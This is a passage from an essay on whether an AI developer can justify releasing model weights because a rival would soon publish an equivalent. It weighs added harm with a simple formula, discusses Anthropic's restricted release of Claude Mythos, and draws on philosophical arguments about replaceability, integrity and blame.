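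AISI warns that its figure of 4 to 7 months for the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made. The security firms that R Street credits with matching Mythos ran many models together, so their results don't show that a single downloadable model can match it. A developer with a model like Mythos therefore can't infer from the average lag that a replacement is four months away.

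### The firms that still publish

At most capability levels measured since 2024, open models have matched closed ones within two to eight months. This suggests that open equivalents of closed models already on sale will arrive within months rather than years. That forecast assumes developers will keep releasing open models, and several of the companies that released the earlier ones have recently changed what they release.

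Meta published its Llama models but offered Muse Spark, its new flagship in April 2026, only as a service. In August it published a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and on 15 October, about six months after the closed version, it released an open-weight version of Muse Spark, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The open counterpart to a closed model can therefore come from the same developer, even after that developer has moved away from open releases.

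Amazon has also started publishing model weights. Its Ergo became the strongest American open-weight model when its weights came out on 1 December, though Raschka puts it about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in the autumn, and OpenAI had already returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025. These releases make the supply of open models less dependent on China than it was a year ago, although none of the three firms has matched the best Chinese open models.

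Alibaba is moving the other way with its top models. It was the first of the four Chinese developers to publish a model at o3's level, and its Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, became one of the most popular open models on Hugging Face. But it offered Qwen3-Max only as a service in September 2025, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, as closed too. The public lost little when Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed, since it scored slightly below the Qwen model that Alibaba had published two months earlier. Qwen4-Max would be a greater loss if it is stronger than anything Alibaba has published.

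## Whether a true prediction justifies the release

Even if a developer is right that someone else will soon publish an equivalent model, it still has to defend premise 5, that a release is not wrong if it leaves the outcome unchanged. In practice a release nearly always changes something, because the other model takes time to arrive and may never come. People who judge acts only by their consequences therefore need to know how much harm the release adds. Others think it also matters who does the harm, or who helps someone else do it.

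### How much harm a release adds

Suppose that people do harm with a public model at a steady rate of h a month, and that the developer looks T months ahead. If it publishes now, the total harm is hT. If it holds back, there is a probability q that another developer publishes an equivalent after D months, in which case holding back prevents D months of harm. With probability 1 − q no replacement arrives, and holding back prevents all T months of it. On average, then, the release adds

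h(qD + (1 − q)T)

If there is an 80 per cent chance that a replacement would appear after six months, the release adds 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 24 = 9.6 months' worth of harm over two years, which is 40 per cent of the total. If the chance is 95 per cent and the wait is three months, it adds about four months' worth, or 17 per cent.

In the first example, half of the 9.6 months comes from the wait and half from the one-in-five chance that nobody else publishes. A developer that treated "very likely" as "certain" would count only the wait and put the added harm at 25 per cent instead of 40. Even a small percentage can be a lot of harm. If criminals would do $1 billion of damage with the model over two years, 17 per cent of that is $170 million.

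### Why the forecast alone can't make a release good

A replacement would bring the benefits of the model as well as the harm. If the benefits run at b a month, the release changes the outcome by

(b − h)(qD + (1 − q)T)

The second bracket is never negative, so whether the release does good or harm depends only on whether b is larger than h. If b is 3 and h is 5, publishing a model that nobody else would publish does a net harm of 48 over two years. With the 80 per cent forecast, the net harm is about 19. The forecast reduces the size of the net benefit or harm, but it never turns one into the other. To defend a harmful release by its consequences, a developer has to show that its own release and the replacement would differ in some way.

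One possible difference is that the rival's release would be worse. Suppose publishing first would stop the rival from publishing at all. With the 80 per cent forecast, the developer causes 24 months of harm to prevent, on average, 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 months of the rival's. Publishing then reduces total harm only if the rival's model would do at least 1.67 times as much net harm each month as the developer's. If the rival publishes anyway and the first release prevents only half of the harm from the rival's model, that model would have to be more than three times as harmful as the developer's.

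The release may also give the model to people who would otherwise have gone without it. EleutherAI argued that the most dangerous actors could afford to copy GPT-3 while most researchers could not. Suppose that well-funded attackers would have their own copy after six months whatever anyone published, while poorer attackers and all the beneficial users would wait the full two years. The benefit needed to justify the release then depends on how much of the harm comes from the well-funded attackers, since the release gives them the model only six months early.

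| Share of the harm done by well-funded attackers | Harm the release adds | Monthly benefit needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.2 months' worth | 26% of the monthly harm |
| 50% | 15 months' worth | 63% of the monthly harm |
| 10% | 22.2 months' worth | 93% of the monthly harm |

EleutherAI's argument can justify a release, which the forecast alone can't do. If its figure of 99 per cent is right, a release can do good on balance even when the model does nearly four times as much harm as good each month. The wait for a public GPT-3 fits the assumption that rich organisations get a copy long before everyone else, but it doesn't show how much of the harm those organisations would do. For a model that lets amateurs break into computers, the well-funded attackers' share would be much lower, as in the last row of the table.

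EleutherAI was also comparing publication with giving researchers no access. A developer can instead give selected people access without publishing the weights, which provides some of the benefit while keeping the model from most attackers.

### What delay bought in the case of Claude Mythos

The formula gives every month of delay the same value, but a month is worth more if people use it to prepare. Suppose a replacement is certain to arrive after six months. If nobody prepares, holding back prevents 25 per cent of the two years' harm. If defenders use the six months to cut the harm in the remaining 18 months by a fifth, holding back prevents 40 per cent.

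Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos is a recent test of how much preparation happens while a model is restricted. Anthropic withheld the weights and also kept the model off general sale. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, the company wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". It accepted the forecast behind the inevitability argument but concluded that defenders should have the model first. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

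Anthropic reported the first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Results were worse for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

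The open-source figures had improved little by November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. He found 5,276 genuine, distinct flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, of which only 217 (about 4 per cent) were marked as fixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had examined 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

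The ledger understates what the delay achieved. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the ledger's total, so it can't cover everything the partners repaired in their own products. It has also been out of date for long periods. Garrity (2026) noted in September that Anthropic had just updated it for the first time since May. Still, the two sets of figures suggest that a delay greatly helps a company with engineers ready to fix its own code, but helps volunteers much less. A longer delay would not have helped the volunteers much without more people to check the reports and write patches.

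It is also unclear how many of these flaws people could have found with models already on sale. The security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* he objects that Anthropic won't release the details that would let others check its claims. Anthropic reported that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. But attackers must also exploit the flaws they find, and Mythos stood out more clearly in tests of this. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

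Delay disadvantaged people outside the programme. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, expected security teams everywhere to face a large number of patches, while only the invited firms had a head start. The Alliance's chief executive, Jim Reavis, said in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can attack anyone who has not yet installed it. Rushing out patches can therefore increase the danger for organisations that are slow to install them.

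Anthropic widened access in stages. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the project. A week later the company released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that these safeguards at first also downgraded requests that looked like distillation, without telling the user. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the downgrades visible. In October Anthropic began offering its most capable models, with fewer blocks on security work, to security professionals who applied and qualified.

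The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that such restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and divert money and attention from making computer systems more resilient. It expected an open model with the same abilities within a year. But it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. This fits the calculation above, since even a temporary delay is worth having if people use it. A developer that publishes weights immediately permanently gives up the chance to let defenders go first.

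### The chemical-weapons scientist

If consequences were all that mattered, premise 5 would be true by definition, and the only question would be whether the outcome stayed the same. Many people find this hard to accept. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, a Polish translation of a 1975 paper, explains why with the example of a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better without such research but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover points out that someone will always take a job as a hired killer or a torturer as well. If the scientist's defence succeeds, it is difficult to find an act so bad that nobody could defend it the same way.

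Glover thinks the argument survives the familiar reply, "What if everyone acted like this?" A full description of the scientist's choice includes the fact that a qualified replacement is waiting, and if everyone in that position accepted the job, the outcome would be the same as if he alone did. Leaving out facts about what others will do can lead to disaster. For example, a country that ignored how its rivals would respond might disarm alone and be destroyed.

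Glover prefers to look for effects that the scientist has overlooked. By refusing, the scientist could do more useful research, while his replacement might not have done anything useful if left free. A refusal on moral grounds might also influence his colleagues, and he could campaign against the weapons without seeming a hypocrite. Some of these effects feed on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls these effects spirals. Developers can create one when their expectations of each other tip the whole group towards release. A developer that holds back also frees its staff for other work and may change what its rivals consider normal.

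These effects don't always settle the matter. Glover imagines a scientist with no influence, a large family and hardly any chance of other work. For that scientist, the effects might favour taking the job. Similarly, an unknown developer's restraint might go unnoticed, even though OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 influenced other laboratories.

Glover separately considers the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The following week, each bandit takes a single bean from each of a hundred bowls. No bandit takes a noticeable amount from anybody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a developer that makes a dangerous capability 5 per cent stronger can't count its contribution as zero just because users would barely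 notice the difference. This reasoning doesn't help in cases where someone else would have caused all of the harm anyway.

### George and the wish to keep one's hands clean

Some philosophers think that what a person takes part in matters as well as the outcome. In *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, Venkatesh quotes the best-known example, which Bernard Williams published in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't easily find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such objections and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

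George's acceptance looks better than his refusal when judged by its consequences, since his family gains and work on the weapons advances more slowly. Williams objected that this ignores George's integrity. George's opposition to such weapons is one of the commitments he lives by, and if he must drop it whenever someone worse would take his place, his own decisions count only as one more means to an outcome.

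Glover discusses a similar principle from Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that lies may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through me. He sees the attraction but thinks that people who follow this principle may be protecting their own moral purity in ways that harm others. In another of Williams's examples, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives and offer to free 19 if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Glover thinks Jim should do it, and Williams thought this was probably right, though not obviously so. Glover adds that people often confuse judging an act with judging the person. They can admire someone who could not bring himself to shoot and still think he chose wrongly.

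Whether the appeal to integrity applies to an AI developer depends on what the developer believes. A company that has told the public a model is too dangerous to release would betray its own commitments by publishing it because a rival was about to. EleutherAI would not be betraying its commitments, since it thought that publication would benefit society. Some participants in the Bonn experiment refused the money even though they were certain that the mice would die anyway, so the wish not to take part affects at least some real decisions.

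Venkatesh, who defends judging acts by their effect on well-being, sees a further problem in George's case. If every scientist in his position took the job because someone worse would otherwise take it, together they would build the weapons they all opposed. A rule against such work would prevent this if everyone followed it, but it would also require George to refuse when refusing made things worse. Venkatesh instead applies the well-being standard to groups as well as individuals. The ten developers in the earlier example may then be acting wrongly as a group if they all publish, even if none of them could have improved matters alone. But companies that compete and make no decisions together are not obviously a group that can act.

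### When being replaceable helps

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill defends the idea that a person's impact is the difference between what she does and what her replacement would have done. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, her impact is one life a week. MacAskill applies this to harmful work too. An engineer who joins an oil company adds no emissions if someone else would have done the same job, and she can give much of her salary to charity.

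The good in this example comes from the donations. Being replaceable means the harm doesn't count against the engineer, but it isn't a reason to take the job, just as it isn't a reason for a developer to release a model.

MacAskill's case is also strongest when nobody ends up worse off than if the replacement had acted. A release rarely meets that condition. If it comes six months before the replacement, people may suffer attacks in those six months that would not otherwise have happened. Even when the total harm is the same, it may fall on different people. MacAskill thinks making some people worse off can be acceptable if the harm is a foreseen but unintended side effect of doing much more good, but he says it seems wrong to cause the deaths of 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101 others. On this view, the benefits needed to justify a release are larger than the break-even figures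 for EleutherAI's argument.

He also limits his argument to which careers an altruist has most reason to choose, and doesn't claim to show what anyone is obliged to do. He refuses to defend careers he calls reprehensible, such as working as a hit man, no matter how much the killer donates.

### When the next in line is worse

Philosophers call George's predicament the moral problem of worse actors. Companies face it too. The Canadian firm Talisman Oil sold its stake in a Sudanese oil venture after campaigners objected that the revenue was funding a civil war. The buyer, an Indian state company, was less open to pressure over human rights, so the oil kept flowing and the campaigners lost influence.

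One answer is that the better actor may sometimes stay, and may even have to, if the next in line would do far more harm. But it would be absurd to say that an officer must lead a massacre because his deputy would otherwise lead the same massacre and also break someone's finger. The less certain the officer is about what his deputy would do, the less weight the comparison deserves.

The problem arises in this form only when one actor's decision keeps the other out. Talisman's stake could have only one owner and George's job only one holder, and George could work slowly once he had the job. A developer that publishes weights doesn't stop a rival from publishing too, and it can't slow down what other people do with the model afterwards. Venkatesh distinguishes pre-emption, where someone else acts because I don't, from overdetermination, where they act whatever I do. If a worse actor is going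 to publish anyway, a developer that publishes first can at best draw users away from it.

### Helping others to do harm

A developer that publishes weights usually doesn't do the harm itself. Someone else downloads the model and decides to attack a hospital with it. On a view that counts only consequences, it makes no difference who carries out the attack, because the patients suffer just as much. Only the likelihood of the attack and the release's contribution to it matter. Glover similarly doubts that an act is worse than an omission with the same foreseeable result, so he would have little reason to treat enabling harm as less serious than doing it.

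MacAskill's distinction between intended and unintended harm helps the developer more. A company that publishes a model for researchers foresees some attacks but doesn't want them, and can weigh them against the good it expects to do. Someone who published a hacking model so that people would use it for crime could not use that defence.

The appeal to integrity applies even to those who don't do the harm personally. George would only develop weapons that others might use, and Talisman only supplied revenue to a government at war, but both had reason to object to their part in it. People who reason this way can also treat publishing a model differently from holding it back. A developer that publishes helps the attackers directly. If it holds back and a rival publishes, it has only failed to prevent the rival from helping them, and the rival is responsible for its own decision.

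### Justification, excuse and reduced blame

A developer that says someone else would have released the model may mean one of three things. It may be offering a justification, claiming that the release was permissible. It may be offering an excuse, admitting that the release was wrong but denying that it is to blame. Or it may accept some blame and ask to be judged less harshly.

Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*, a short essay prompted by Tony Blair's defence of British arms exports in 2002, rejects the first claim. It argues that even people who judge acts by their consequences must call an act wrong if its consequences are bad. This doesn't follow, because such people compare an act with its alternatives, and Jim's case shows that an act with a terrible result can still be the best one available. The essay is more convincing about blame. If a group of young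 men is determined to rob an old man, the one who does it is still to blame even though one of his friends would have done it instead.

An excuse usually needs something like a threat or an honest mistake, not just someone else who would have done the same thing. The essay accepts that people deserve some sympathy if they do terrible things to avoid being punished or killed. Competitive pressure is a weaker excuse. Venkatesh retells the story of Chuck Prince, the head of Citigroup, who expanded the bank's risky mortgage business from 2005 while rivals were profiting from theirs. If he had refused, the bank would probably have kept losing ground or replaced him. Prince said that "as long as the music is playing, you got to get up and dance". The pressure makes his decision easier to understand, but refusing would have put his job and the bank's market share at risk, not his life.

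A developer has a better claim to reduced blame if it really expected a worse release and tried to limit the damage. On one account of the moral problem of worse actors, someone who acts for this reason still does something objectionable and takes on further duties. A developer in that position should say publicly that it would prefer nobody to release such a model, support rules that would stop both its rivals and itself, and help pay for the harm its release causes. The defence is believable for one reluctant release with a named rival close behind, but a company that releases every model it builds and always blames some unnamed competitor probably wanted to release them anyway.
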